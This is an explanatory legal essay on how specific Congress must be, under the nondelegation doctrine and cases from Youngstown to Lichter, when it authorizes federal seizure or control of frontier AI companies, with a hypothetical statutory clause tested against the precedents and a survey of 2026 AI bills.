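# How Specific Congress Must Be When It Authorizes Federal Control of AI Companies

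## What it means for Congress to delegate control of an AI company

The nondelegation doctrine is the rule of United States constitutional law that Congress may not transfer its legislative power to anyone else. It rests on Article I, Section 1, which vests in Congress all the legislative powers that the Constitution grants. Congress still gives officials a great deal of discretion, and each such grant is a delegation. For example, a statute may tell an agency to set railway rates and let it decide what rate is reasonable, or tell the President to act in an emergency and let the President decide when one exists. Courts accept nearly all delegations, and the doctrine prohibits only the few that go too far.

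Members of Congress have recently proposed laws that would let federal officials block or halt the work of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A future law might go further and let the government take over a developer. A "control statute" is any law that lets the federal government seize, operate or give binding orders to a private company. Its drafters must decide how much Congress has to settle in the text and how much it can leave to the President.

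### Why a takeover needs a statute

The President cannot seize an industry on his own authority merely because the country needs its products. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steel companies and their union failed to agree on a contract, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was to begin, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States and follow his directions. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress took no action. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Court ruled for them.

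Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that the President's power to take the property had to come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes let President Truman take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Black held that neither the President's constitutional command of the armed forces nor his constitutional duty to execute the laws allowed him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. He also wrote that Congress could authorize such a taking.

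Justice William O. Douglas reached the same result by way of money. A seizure of even a week is a taking, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation, and only Congress can raise the funds. So only Congress can authorize the seizure, or ratify it afterwards. (A permanent taking, Douglas added, would amount to nationalizing the industry.)

Lawyers now read the case mostly through Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential acts by their relation to Congress. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, and a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions" in its favor. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he acts in a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends heavily on events. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last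 category because Congress had already passed laws on how the government could acquire industrial plants.

Jackson's account limits even an authorized President to his own powers plus "all that Congress can delegate." *Youngstown* did not decide how much Congress can delegate, and Justice Felix Frankfurter expressly declined to say which powers Congress must exercise itself. A statute authorizing the President to control AI companies would supply the authorization that was missing in *Youngstown*, but it would raise the delegation question that the case left open.

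### The intelligible principle

*Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (Whittingham, 2025) traces the idea behind the doctrine to John Locke, who argued in 1690 that a legislature holds its power by delegation from the people and so cannot pass it on. Chief Justice John Marshall brought the idea into American law in *Wayman v. Southard* (1825). He wrote that Congress could not delegate "strictly and exclusively legislative" powers but could make a general provision and let others "fill up the details." He admitted that nobody had drawn an exact line between the two.

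The test that courts use today comes from a dispute over an import duty. The Tariff Act of 1922 required the President to adjust a duty whenever he found, after an investigation, that it did not equalize production costs in the United States and the main competing country. In 1924, President Calvin Coolidge used the act to raise the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, by proclamation from four cents a pound to six. An importer who had to pay the higher rate on a shipment to New York argued that Congress had handed its taxing power to the President.

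Chief Justice William Howard Taft's opinion in *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928) agreed with the importer that Congress violates the Constitution if it transfers its legislative power to the President, but upheld the tariff. Taft wrote that Congress does not make a forbidden delegation if it lays down "an intelligible principle" and directs the official to conform to it. He borrowed from an Ohio judge the distinction between discretion over what the law shall be, which Congress cannot hand over, and discretion over how to carry it out, which Congress can. In this case, Congress had chosen the policy of equalizing costs, and the President had only to find the numbers needed to apply it.

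Congress wrote a lot of detail into that statute. It listed factors for comparing costs, including wages, materials and wholesale prices. The Tariff Commission had to investigate, with public notice and a hearing, before the President could proclaim any change. He could not change a rate by more than 50 percent or move goods between the dutiable and free lists, and he had to modify or end a change once the cost difference behind it had shifted or disappeared. The test requires little of this detail. In the same opinion, Taft cited with approval the law on railway rates, in which Congress had told a commission in substance only that rates must be just, reasonable and not discriminatory. Congress can therefore satisfy the test with a formula and a cap, or with a few general adjectives like these.

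Courts have mostly accepted such adjectives as enough guidance from Congress. The *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax." The Supreme Court has used it to strike down legislation only twice, in *Panama Refining* and *Schechter*, both in 1935. The current test requires Congress to make clear a general policy and the boundaries of the authority it delegates.

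### What a control statute contains

Government "control" of an AI company can mean any of four powers. The government could take possession of the company's property, which for an AI developer would include data centers and the files that make up its trained models. It could operate the company, through its own officials or through managers who answer to them. It could leave the owners in charge and give them binding orders, for instance to test a model or delay its release. Or it could shut a system down, which requires no federal manager but could cost the owners more than a brief occupation would. Truman's order combined possession, operation and the power to issue further orders. The bills now before Congress rely instead on binding orders and shutdowns. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes proposals that would let the government block dangerous models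 and, in one case, issue emergency orders to halt.

A control statute has four parts, whichever power it grants. The first is the coverage definition, which sets the companies or systems the law applies to. For example, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July 2026 version of a bill called the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and sorts developers into higher tiers by what they spend. The second is the trigger, the fact or finding that must exist before anyone may use the power. In the 1922 tariff, the trigger was a finding, after investigation, that costs differed. The other two parts are the permitted actions and the limits, such as an end date, a cap or a duty to pay.

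The last part is review, which lets a court or another body check the official's decision. Legislators can require review before the action as well as after. For example, a draft bill by the AI developer Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would have allowed the government to block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

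Frankfurter's concurrence in *Youngstown* shows how Congress used to specify these parts. He counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized the seizure of production, transport, communications or storage facilities, always with limits. Some statutes applied only in war or when war was imminent. Many required a particular event first, such as an owner's refusal to meet the government's supply needs. One ended federal operation sixty days after a plant had recovered its productive efficiency. Congress often named the agency that would act, and it usually set detailed rules for compensation. In 1947 it considered and rejected a standing power to seize plants in emergencies; the House voted down one version by more than three to one.

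That history is evidence of what Congress thought prudent, but it does not establish what the Constitution requires. Frankfurter did not cite it for that purpose; he cited the statutes to show that Congress had deliberately kept the seizure power from Truman.

### A specimen clause

The following clause comes from no bill. It is a specimen, deliberately bare, on which to try out what the courts have held:

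> Whenever the President deems it necessary for the national security, the President may take possession of, operate or direct any developer of advanced artificial intelligence.

It covers "any developer of advanced artificial intelligence" but does not define "advanced." A company with a hundred thousand specialized chips would be covered, and perhaps a university laboratory would be too. It grants three of the four powers by name and probably the fourth by implication, since ordering a developer to switch off a system is one way to direct that developer. It sets no limits and provides for no review. It also omits compensation, but that omission matters least because the Fifth Amendment would require payment anyway.

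The specimen clause's trigger depends on what the President "deems" necessary, which is a judgment rather than a fact that someone else could check. Such triggers have a precedent. As Taft recounted, the Court had upheld an 1890 tariff law that let the President end the free entry of sugar, coffee and some other goods from a country whose own duties on American products he might "deem to be reciprocally unequal and unreasonable." But that law limited him to a short list of goods and fixed the duties that would follow, so he decided only whether they would apply. Under the specimen clause, the President decides whether to act, what the action will be, and which company it will affect.

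The government's best answer would be that "necessary for the national security" is an intelligible principle. Several of the seizure statutes in Frankfurter's survey used similar wording, but they also had other limits. A court would have to decide whether the phrase is enough without them.

### Three questions for a challenger

A developer that wanted its company back could put three questions to a court:

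1. **Does the statute grant this power?** Truman lost here, because he had no statute to point to. A President with a vaguely worded one may lose too: under the major questions doctrine, which figured in the tariff case *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), courts will not read a power of vast economic or political significance into a statute without clear congressional authorization.
2. **Could Congress grant the power in these terms?** This is the nondelegation question, and the intelligible principle is the test.
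3. **Was the trigger met?** A valid law may clearly allow seizures and still not allow this one, if the required finding is missing or the emergency has not occurred.

If a developer shows that the statute doesn't cover a seizure, or that the statute's conditions for one weren't met, it defeats that seizure but leaves the law in force, whereas if it wins on delegation, the court strikes down the power itself. Judges tend to decide the delegation question last. Justice Frankfurter called it a basic rule that a court should not decide a constitutional issue when it can honestly decide the case without doing so.

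The drafter also faces a tradeoff between the questions. A developer could hardly prove that the President had failed to meet a trigger as loose as the specimen's, but that same looseness exposes the clause to a delegation challenge. A precise trigger is safer on delegation, but it gives the developer a standard to litigate, and in a crisis the executive may find it as cumbersome as Truman's lawyers found the Defense Production Act.

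### Where the bills stand in December 2026

No bill described so far is law. As of December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

- The SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft; its sponsors published an outline on November 19, in a release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would let the regulator require companies to keep within bounds on how fast their models' capabilities grow.
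- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act began as H.R. 9925, which Rep. Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte's name on the new version.

Three other bills, which are also not law, tie federal control to different triggers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act uses computing power, the AI Kill Switch Act uses an incident, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a system's capabilities.

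Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress lacked consensus and that President Donald Trump still opposed regulation. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. Under Jackson's scheme, the strength of such executive demands depends on whether any statute supports them.

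The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

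## Panama Refining and Schechter (1935): the two statutes struck down

Both decisions concerned provisions of one law, the National Industrial Recovery Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on June 16, 1933, during the Depression. In January 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a short provision on oil. In May it struck down the much larger one under which Roosevelt approved codes of rules for whole industries.

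In Section 1 of the Act, the declaration of policy, Congress declared a national emergency and listed its goals: fewer obstructions to interstate commerce, cooperation within trades, an end to unfair competition, the fullest use of industry's capacity, no undue restriction of production (except temporarily), more purchasing power, less unemployment, better labor standards and the conservation of natural resources. Much of the argument in both cases was about whether that list gave the President any guidance.

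### Hot oil

In 1933 crude oil fell to ten cents a barrel, according to *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan 293 U.S. 388 (1935)*, an Encyclopedia.com entry. States had set production quotas but could not enforce them, and they wanted federal help. The industry called oil produced beyond a quota "hot oil."

Congress responded with section 9(c), which is two sentences long. The first authorized the President "to prohibit the transportation in interstate and foreign commerce" of petroleum "produced or withdrawn from storage in excess of the amount permitted" by state law or by a valid regulation or order under it. The second made violating such a presidential order a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both.

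Roosevelt imposed the ban on July 11, 1933, in an order that repeated the words of section 9(c) and gave no reasons. The Secretary of the Interior then required producers, shippers and refiners to file sworn monthly statements and to keep their books open to inspectors. The Panama Refining Company, which owned a refinery in Texas, sued along with several oil producers. Its complaint described federal officials gauging tanks and digging up pipelines. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the companies by eight votes to one in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935). The Court had never before struck down an act of Congress for delegating too much power.

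(Some of the producers had also attacked a production limit in a federal code for the petroleum industry. Roosevelt had in fact deleted that paragraph before they sued, but with so little publicity that the companies, the prosecutors and the lower courts all argued over a rule that did not exist. The justices left the code alone.)

### The three inquiries

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, assumed that Congress itself could have banned hot oil from interstate commerce. Whether to ban it was then a question of legislative policy, so he searched the Act for a policy that Congress had declared on the subject, a standard for the President's action, and a finding that the President had to make before acting.

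Section 9(c) contained none of them. Hughes accepted that Congress had defined the subject of the ban, which was oil in excess of state quotas. But Congress had not indicated when or why the President should impose the ban, so he could impose it or not as he saw fit.

Hughes then looked at the rest of the Act, where Congress had set conditions on other presidential powers. A neighboring provision let the President start proceedings to split a pipeline company from its holding company only if the pipeline's unfair practices or exorbitant rates tended to create a monopoly. Another let him restrict imports only after the Tariff Commission had investigated and he had found the necessary facts.

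That left section 1, whose aims supported different decisions. A President who wanted to conserve natural resources would ban hot oil, while one who wanted commerce to flow freely and industry to run at full capacity might allow it. Congress had not told the President which aim to prefer or required him to identify the conditions that made a ban necessary.

Hughes also rejected the idea that courts should uphold the grant because a President can be expected to act for the public good. Good motives, he wrote, are no substitute for constitutional authority. If Congress could delegate this choice, it could delegate the same choice about any other commodity to any official or board.

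The majority also objected to Roosevelt's order. Even if section 1 had contained usable conditions, the President would have had to find that they were met and show that he had done so, and his order contained no finding. So an order can be invalid even under a well-drafted statute if the President skips this step.

### Cardozo's dissent

Justice Benjamin Cardozo called his disagreement narrow. He agreed that a valid delegation needs a reasonably clear standard, but he thought the Act had one. Under the Act as a whole, the President was to ban hot oil when he believed, given conditions in the industry, that a ban would advance the policies in section 1. Cardozo argued that law-abiding dealers faced unfair competition from lawbreakers, that producers who ignored the quotas were wasting the oil fields, and that the collapse in prices was adding to unemployment. If the Act's aims conflicted,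 he considered industrial recovery the ultimate goal, which the others served. He added that if the Act had two possible readings, a court should choose the one that kept it valid.

He also explained why Congress might sensibly have left the timing open. In June 1933 nobody knew how many states would adopt valid quotas, how widely producers would obey them, or whether the industry would stabilize without a ban. The President's discretion was also small, since he had some choice "as to the occasion, but none whatever as to the means."

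Cardozo relied on a case from the War of 1812 to address the missing finding. President James Madison had called out state militias under a law that applied when the country was in imminent danger of invasion, but he had never formally declared that such a danger existed. The Court upheld the call-up and presumed that he had done his duty. Cardozo would have ruled for the oil companies only if they showed that the ban had no conceivable connection to the Act's policies.

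The two justices also disagreed about a 1794 national security statute that let President George Washington lay an embargo on ships whenever he thought public safety required it. Cardozo treated the embargo law as a precedent for section 9(c). Hughes replied that no court had ever ruled on the law and that it dealt with foreign relations, where the President has powers of his own. He added that the law limited Washington, who could act only while Congress was out of session, and that any embargo would lapse 15 days after Congress reconvened.

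Cardozo was right that the grant of power was small. The President had only a yes-or-no decision about one kind of oil, and the states determined which barrels were lawful. But Hughes could answer from the text, because Congress had left out the condition for using the power and Cardozo had to infer it.

### The codes of fair competition

Section 3 of the Act was much broader. It let a trade association draft a "code of fair competition" for its industry and submit it to the President. Once he approved it, the code bound every firm in the trade, including those that had opposed it. Each violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500, and each day it continued counted as a new offense. The President could add conditions and exemptions to a code, and could write one himself for an industry that had none.

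In April 1934 Roosevelt approved a Live Poultry Code for New York City and the surrounding area. Trade associations representing about 90 percent of the local industry sponsored it. The code set a maximum work week of 40 hours for most employees and a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour, banned employing children under 16, and required weekly reports on prices and sales. It also required "straight killing," which meant that a butcher buying from a slaughterhouse had to take a whole coop or half coop of chickens and could not pick out individual birds.

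The Schechters ran two slaughterhouse businesses in Brooklyn. Federal prosecutors charged them with 60 counts and won convictions on 19. Ten of the convictions were for letting customers choose their chickens, and one was for selling an unfit chicken to a butcher. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned every conviction.

The government had asked the Court to consider the code system in light of the economic crisis. Hughes, who again wrote the main opinion, answered that "extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power." He then turned to the meaning of "fair competition," which the Act did not define. In the common law, "unfair competition" had mostly meant passing off one's goods as a rival's. The Federal Trade Commission Act used a broader phrase, "unfair methods of competition," but had a commission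 apply it case by case, after a formal complaint, a hearing and findings based on evidence, subject to court review. The codes were not confined to either meaning and could include anything likely to advance the aims in section 1.

Unlike the oil provision, section 3 required findings. The President had to find that a code's sponsors were truly representative and did not unfairly restrict their membership, but that only determined who could propose a code. He had to find that the code would not promote monopolies or oppress small businesses, which left almost every other question open. He also had to find that the code would "tend to effectuate the policy" of the Act, which Hughes dismissed as "really but a statement of an opinion." Roosevelt had recited all of these findings in his order approving the poultry code, but the Court still struck it down.

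The government also argued that an industry's members knew best what was fair. Hughes thought it obvious that Congress could not give trade associations the power to make law. The Court returned to this objection to private delegation in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936).

Cardozo agreed with the majority this time, in a concurrence that Justice Harlan Stone joined. He still thought the oil decision had gone too far, but he called section 3 "a roving commission to inquire into evils and upon discovery correct them" and "delegation running riot." He would have accepted codes that only banned unfair practices that an inquiry had found in a particular industry. He also did not object to trade associations giving advice, since only the President's approval made a code law. But he rejected a power to write whatever rules might help an industry prosper.

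As a second ground for its decision, the Court held that the Schechters' wages, hours and local sales lay beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce, so it would have overturned the convictions even if Congress had written the poultry code itself. The Court soon moved away from that narrow view of the commerce power, and in 1941 it upheld federal regulation of employment conditions. It never repudiated the delegation holding in the same way.

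### Two different defects

Hughes distinguished the two cases. In *Panama Refining*, Congress had defined what the President could prohibit but had given him unlimited discretion over whether to prohibit it. Hughes called the question in *Schechter* "more fundamental" because Congress had not adequately defined what the codes were to be about.

Congress might have saved section 9(c) by adding one sentence, such as a requirement that the President first find that hot oil was driving law-abiding producers out of business. Section 3 already required several findings, so adding another would not have saved it. Congress would have had to decide what kinds of rules the codes could contain, or at least what kinds of wrongdoing they could address.

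The number of businesses affected also matters, though neither opinion gave a formula for weighing it. Section 3 applied to "a host of different trades and industries," and Hughes counted that against it. The Court also struck down Section 9(c), even though it applied to only one commodity.

### How often challenges succeed

Lawyers often describe 1935 as the end of an era in which courts strictly enforced limits on delegation. Whittington and Iuliano, in *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2017), tested that account by searching a legal database for every nondelegation challenge that federal courts and state supreme courts had decided up to 1940. They found 2,506 cases, and the courts struck down all or part of a statute in 421 of them, about one in six.

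State courts decided more than 85 percent of the cases and accounted for 90 percent of the invalidations. They ruled against the legislature 18 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for federal courts, and no federal court did so before 1880. Invalidations jumped briefly in the early 1930s and then fell back. On these figures, *Panama Refining* and *Schechter* look like exceptions rather than the end of a strict tradition.

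Courts struck down 20 percent of the delegations to executives, mainly presidents and governors, but only 13 percent of those to agencies. That is a concern for anyone drafting a takeover law, but the gap is weak evidence about how a court would treat a President, because there were only about 125 executive cases and many concerned state law.

Iuliano and Whittington (2018) also collected later challenges, and concluded in *The Nondelegation Doctrine* that the doctrine had disappeared at the federal level while state courts had become more willing to use it. Ballotpedia's *The Nondelegation Doctrine*, a summary of the article, puts the total at 1,075 cases between 1940 and 2015 and reports that the overall rate of invalidation was much the same as before the New Deal. Federal appeals courts still occasionally struck down a delegation. Whittington and Iuliano cite a 1999 ruling on air quality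 standards and a 2013 ruling on Amtrak, both of which the Supreme Court overturned.

These rates describe only the cases that people chose to litigate, so they can't give the odds for any particular statute. The facts of the successful challenges are probably more useful. Iuliano and Whittington describe, for example, a pre-New Deal Tennessee law that told county courts to levy enough tax to cover the county's expenses for the coming year, with no limit on the rate. The state's supreme court pointed out that a county could tax land at its full value and then sell it when the owner failed to pay. Iuliano and Whittington found that the delegations courts struck down before 1940 generally gave officials very wide discretion.

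### Testing the specimen clause

The sample clause lets the President "take possession of, operate or direct any developer of advanced artificial intelligence" whenever he "deems it necessary for the national security."

A developer would first point out that the President does not have to establish any fact, such as that a system is dangerous or that a developer has refused an order. The government could reply that he must at least conclude that national security requires the step, which is more than Roosevelt had to conclude under section 9(c). But that reply largely fails under *Schechter*, where the Court treated a finding that a code would advance the Act's policy as only an opinion. A conclusion that a takeover is "necessary" looks like an opinion too. Reciting it in an order would not help much, since Roosevelt's recitals did not help him.

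The developer could then object to the range of permitted actions. Section 9(c) allowed only one act, which is why Cardozo was willing to uphold it, the only justice who was. The specimen also lets the President "direct" a developer, so he could set its prices, choose its customers, rewrite its safety rules or stop its research. He would decide both when to act and how. Even Cardozo might have seen this as a roving commission, although one confined to a single industry.

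The government also has good arguments that the specimen differs from the provisions struck down in 1935. The specimen names one purpose and covers one industry. Section 1 of the Recovery Act listed many purposes and left the President to pick among them, and the codes could cover nearly every industry. The specimen creates no crime, whereas both 1935 provisions let the President create rules that carried criminal penalties, and Hughes relied on those penalties when he insisted on a stated finding. An order to take over one company is also easier to describe as carrying out a law than a wage code for every poultry dealer in New York is.

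The government could cite the embargo law of 1794 as precedent for a trigger that depends on the President's opinion about public safety. The precedent is imperfect because Washington's power concerned shipping and foreign relations and expired soon after Congress returned, while the specimen would let a President run an American company indefinitely.

On the 1935 opinions alone, the developer has the better case, and "direct" is the hardest word in the clause to defend. Possession and operation are at least identifiable acts, so Congress might fix that part by requiring a finding of fact, as it might have fixed section 9(c). The power to direct has the same problem as the codes, so Congress would have to say what kinds of orders it covers. The government's best hope would be to persuade a court to give more weight to later decisions, especially those that upheld wartime grants of power in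 similarly loose words.

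## Wartime takeovers, 1918 to 1948: broad grants upheld

The closest precedent for the specimen clause predates the 1935 decisions. In July 1918, during the war with Germany, the U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution To authorize the President, in time of war* (1918) gave President Woodrow Wilson power over the telephone and telegraph companies, to use "whenever he shall deem it necessary for the national security or defense." The specimen's trigger is nearly identical. The House vote was 222 to 4, according to Voteview's *65th Congress > House > Vote 178*.

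### The telephone takeover

The resolution let the President supervise, or take possession of and control, any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system. He could operate it "in such manner as may be needful or desirable," which is about as vague on method as the specimen. Congress defined the limits much more carefully. The President could use the power only during the war, and federal control had to end once he proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty. Owners had a right to just compensation. The President set the amount, and an owner who thought it too low could collect 75 percent of it and sue for the rest.

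Wilson used the power six days after the resolution passed. He took over every telephone and telegraph system in the country, including their supplies, and put the Postmaster General in charge, who was allowed to run them through the existing managers. Under contracts made in October, the government paid the telephone companies agreed sums and kept the earnings.

The case was about the price of local calls. In December 1918, after the fighting had stopped, the Postmaster General ordered new rates. South Dakota sued to stop the companies from charging more than the state allowed, and the state supreme court ruled in its favor. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919). Justice Louis Brandeis dissented without writing an opinion.

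Most of the argument was about a proviso that preserved the states' "lawful police regulations," which the Court held did not include rate-setting. South Dakota's lawyers made the delegation argument in one sentence, contending that Congress cannot give the President legislative power to make rates for the future. Chief Justice Edward White replied almost as briefly that Congress could confer this authority under its war power, as the Court had just said in a companion case about railroads. He rejected the remaining objections by citing the "completeness of the war power." White did not look for a standard that guided Wilson, and Taft did not set out the "intelligible principle" test until nine years later.

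The state also argued that conditions in July 1918 had not justified a takeover, and it attacked the government's motives. White replied that this was a complaint about the abuse of a power, and that such complaints were "beyond the reach of judicial power." If a court applied that holding to the specimen, a developer could not argue that the President was wrong to deem a takeover necessary.

A 1916 law empowered the President "in time of war" to take over transportation systems and use them to move troops and war material, as the Minnesota Supreme Court recounted in *Lavalle v. Northern Pacific Railway Co* (1919). Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917, and three months later Congress passed the Federal Control Act to govern how he ran them. In the railroad case, *Northern Pacific Railway Company v. North Dakota* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had full possession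 and could set even local rates.

White's few sentences on delegation would be a weak basis for upholding a modern takeover law. But a developer would find *Dakota Central* harder to dismiss because the Court later treated it as a delegation precedent in the price-control case described below.

### Montgomery Ward and the word "production"

Congress wrote a much tighter seizure power during the Second World War. Section 3 of the War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943 covered any plant, mine or facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of things that might be needed for the war effort or useful to it. Before a seizure, the President had to investigate, then find and proclaim that a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted operations, that the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort, and that a seizure was necessary to keep the facility operating.

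The government seized companies during labor disputes more than four dozen times in World War II, according to Waxman and Weitzman's *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (2020). Most of these companies made war materials, but Montgomery Ward mainly sold clothes, furniture and farm supplies by mail and through some 600 stores. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit noted in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945) that the company's three factories made less than 2 percent of its products.

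The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey the National War Labor Board, which could decide labor disputes but could not enforce its decisions. In April 1944 Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the Chicago headquarters, and two soldiers carried Avery out of the building. The government returned the property within two weeks. After another strike that December, the Secretary of War took over Ward facilities in nine cities, and the government asked a federal court to declare the seizure lawful. Roosevelt's order recited findings in nearly the words of the Act, whereas Hughes had found no such findings in the hot oil order.

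In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945), Judge Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held section 3 constitutional in one sentence, without saying what standards he had applied. But he ruled that it did not cover Ward. None of the dictionaries he consulted defined "production" to include distribution, and he assumed that Congress, in a wartime law, means to restrain citizens no more than its language clearly indicates. He also rejected the government's fallback argument that the President could seize the company without a statute.

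A divided Seventh Circuit reversed. As Waxman and Weitzman explain, the majority read "production" to include handling and transporting goods. The government returned the stores in October 1945, shortly before it had to respond in the Supreme Court. In *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1945), the Court then vacated the Seventh Circuit's judgment and had the case dismissed as moot. The litigation therefore left no binding precedent, though Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won on the statute.

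Section 3 was easy to defend against a delegation challenge. Its weak point was its definition of who was covered, and the specimen's definition is weaker still. Two courts disagreed about the ordinary word "production," and "developer of advanced artificial intelligence" gives a company much more room to argue that it isn't covered. For instance, a firm that only rents out data centers, or only sells access to models that others trained, could argue that it is not a developer.

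### "Fair and equitable" prices

The Supreme Court explained its tolerance for vague wartime standards more fully in two cases about money. The first concerned the Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942, which let a Price Administrator set maximum prices when prices had risen, or threatened to rise, in a way inconsistent with the Act's purposes. He had to choose maximums that "in his judgment will be generally fair and equitable" and would serve those purposes. As far as practicable, he had to consider prices in the first half of October 1941 and adjust for factors such as changes in costs. He also had to publish the considerations behind each regulation. Congress set the Act to expire in June 1943, then in October 1942 extended it by a year.

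Meat dealers convicted in Massachusetts of selling beef above the maximum price argued that Congress had given away its power over prices. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Chief Justice Harlan Stone, who had joined Cardozo's opinion against the poultry code, reasoned that Congress had chosen the goal of preventing inflation, the method of capping prices, and standards for deciding when to cap them and at what level. In the Recovery Act, Congress had left the contents of the codes undefined and let private industry write them. Stone would strike down a delegation only if its standards were too weak for a court to tell whether the official had obeyed Congress.

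Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, counted seven separate purposes in the Act and thought that almost any decision would serve one of them. Some conflicted, because low prices protect consumers but may discourage production, and the Administrator alone would decide how to balance them. Hughes had made the same objection to the Recovery Act's list of aims, and Roberts concluded that the Court had now overruled *Schechter*. Roberts was right that the purposes gave little guidance. But the Administrator's main tool was a price cap, and he could not use the Act to write a whole code of conduct for the meat trade.

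Both sides could use Stone's opinion in a dispute over the specimen. The developer would rely on his test, since no court could tell whether a President had disobeyed an instruction to do what he deems necessary. The government would cite Stone's list of delegations the Court had already upheld. The list includes *Dakota Central*, which he described as a case about running telegraph lines "whenever deemed necessary for the national security or defense." Stone did not explain how that grant would pass his test. It might pass because the 1918 resolution had an end date and a short list of covered systems, which a court could at least have enforced.

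### "Excessive profits"

After Pearl Harbor, the armed services ordered new kinds of equipment in such quantities that nobody could estimate the cost. The House voted to cap profits on war contracts at 6 percent. The War Department objected that a flat cap would slow production, and Congress passed the Renegotiation Act of April 1942 instead. The Act directed department heads to reopen the price of a war contract whenever they thought the contractor had made, or was likely to make, "excessive profits," and let them recover the excess.

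Congress did not define "excessive profits" at first. In October 1942 it added a circular definition, which covered whatever amount renegotiation found to be excessive. By mid-1947 the government had recovered about $10.4 billion, before tax credits.

Contractors who had refused to pay argued that Congress had given officials too little policy to follow. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Lichter v. United States* (1948). Justice Harold Burton wrote that a constitutional power includes enough power to delegate to make it effective, which he thought especially important in war. He pointed to a War Department directive of August 1942 that listed factors for judging profits. Congress had known of the directive when it amended the Act that October, and in 1944 it wrote a similar list into the law. Burton also thought "excessive" was clear enough in context. The Constitution uses the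 same word for bail and fines, and in his view Congress did not have to supply a formula for a program meant to be flexible.

Burton's use of the directive is the least convincing part of the opinion, because officials wrote the directive after Congress had made the grant. The limits he listed are more persuasive. The Act lasted only for the war and a short time afterward, covered only contracts connected with certain war departments, and named the senior officials responsible. From 1944 a contractor could also have the Tax Court decide the amount afresh. The money came from the government, so the Act was closer to a payment term than to a takeover. Burton praised renegotiation as the alternative to conscripting property and workers, though he had no doubt that Congress could requisition property in wartime.

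### Does national security permit looser grants?

The government could use these cases to argue that Congress may be less specific whenever the subject is national security, but some of the argument's premises depend on there being a war.

The argument for broad grants begins with the claim that the power to defend the country extends to private industry and lets Congress delegate broadly. In peacetime Congress can still raise armies and regulate commerce, so it could certainly reach an AI company. Justice Clarence Thomas has gone further and listed powers that he thinks Congress may delegate freely. But White and Burton were both describing the power to wage a war already under way, and Congress was stricter when it legislated in peace. The railroad law of 1916, passed before the United States entered the First World War, applied only in wartime. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service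 Act, passed in 1940, let the President seize a plant only after its owner had refused a government order for war materials. These laws make it hard to claim that peacetime defense requires looser conditions, though they don't prove that the Constitution requires conditions like these.

The government would also argue that nobody can predict an emergency in enough detail to legislate for it. This premise fits AI well, because legislators can't list today what a dangerous system will be able to do in two years, just as procurement officers in 1942 couldn't price a weapon that no one had built. That uncertainty justifies leaving open which system is dangerous and when to act, but it is a poor reason to say nothing about how long federal control may last or what orders the President may give. In July 1918 Congress didn't know how the war would go, and it still wrote an end date and a rule for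 compensation.

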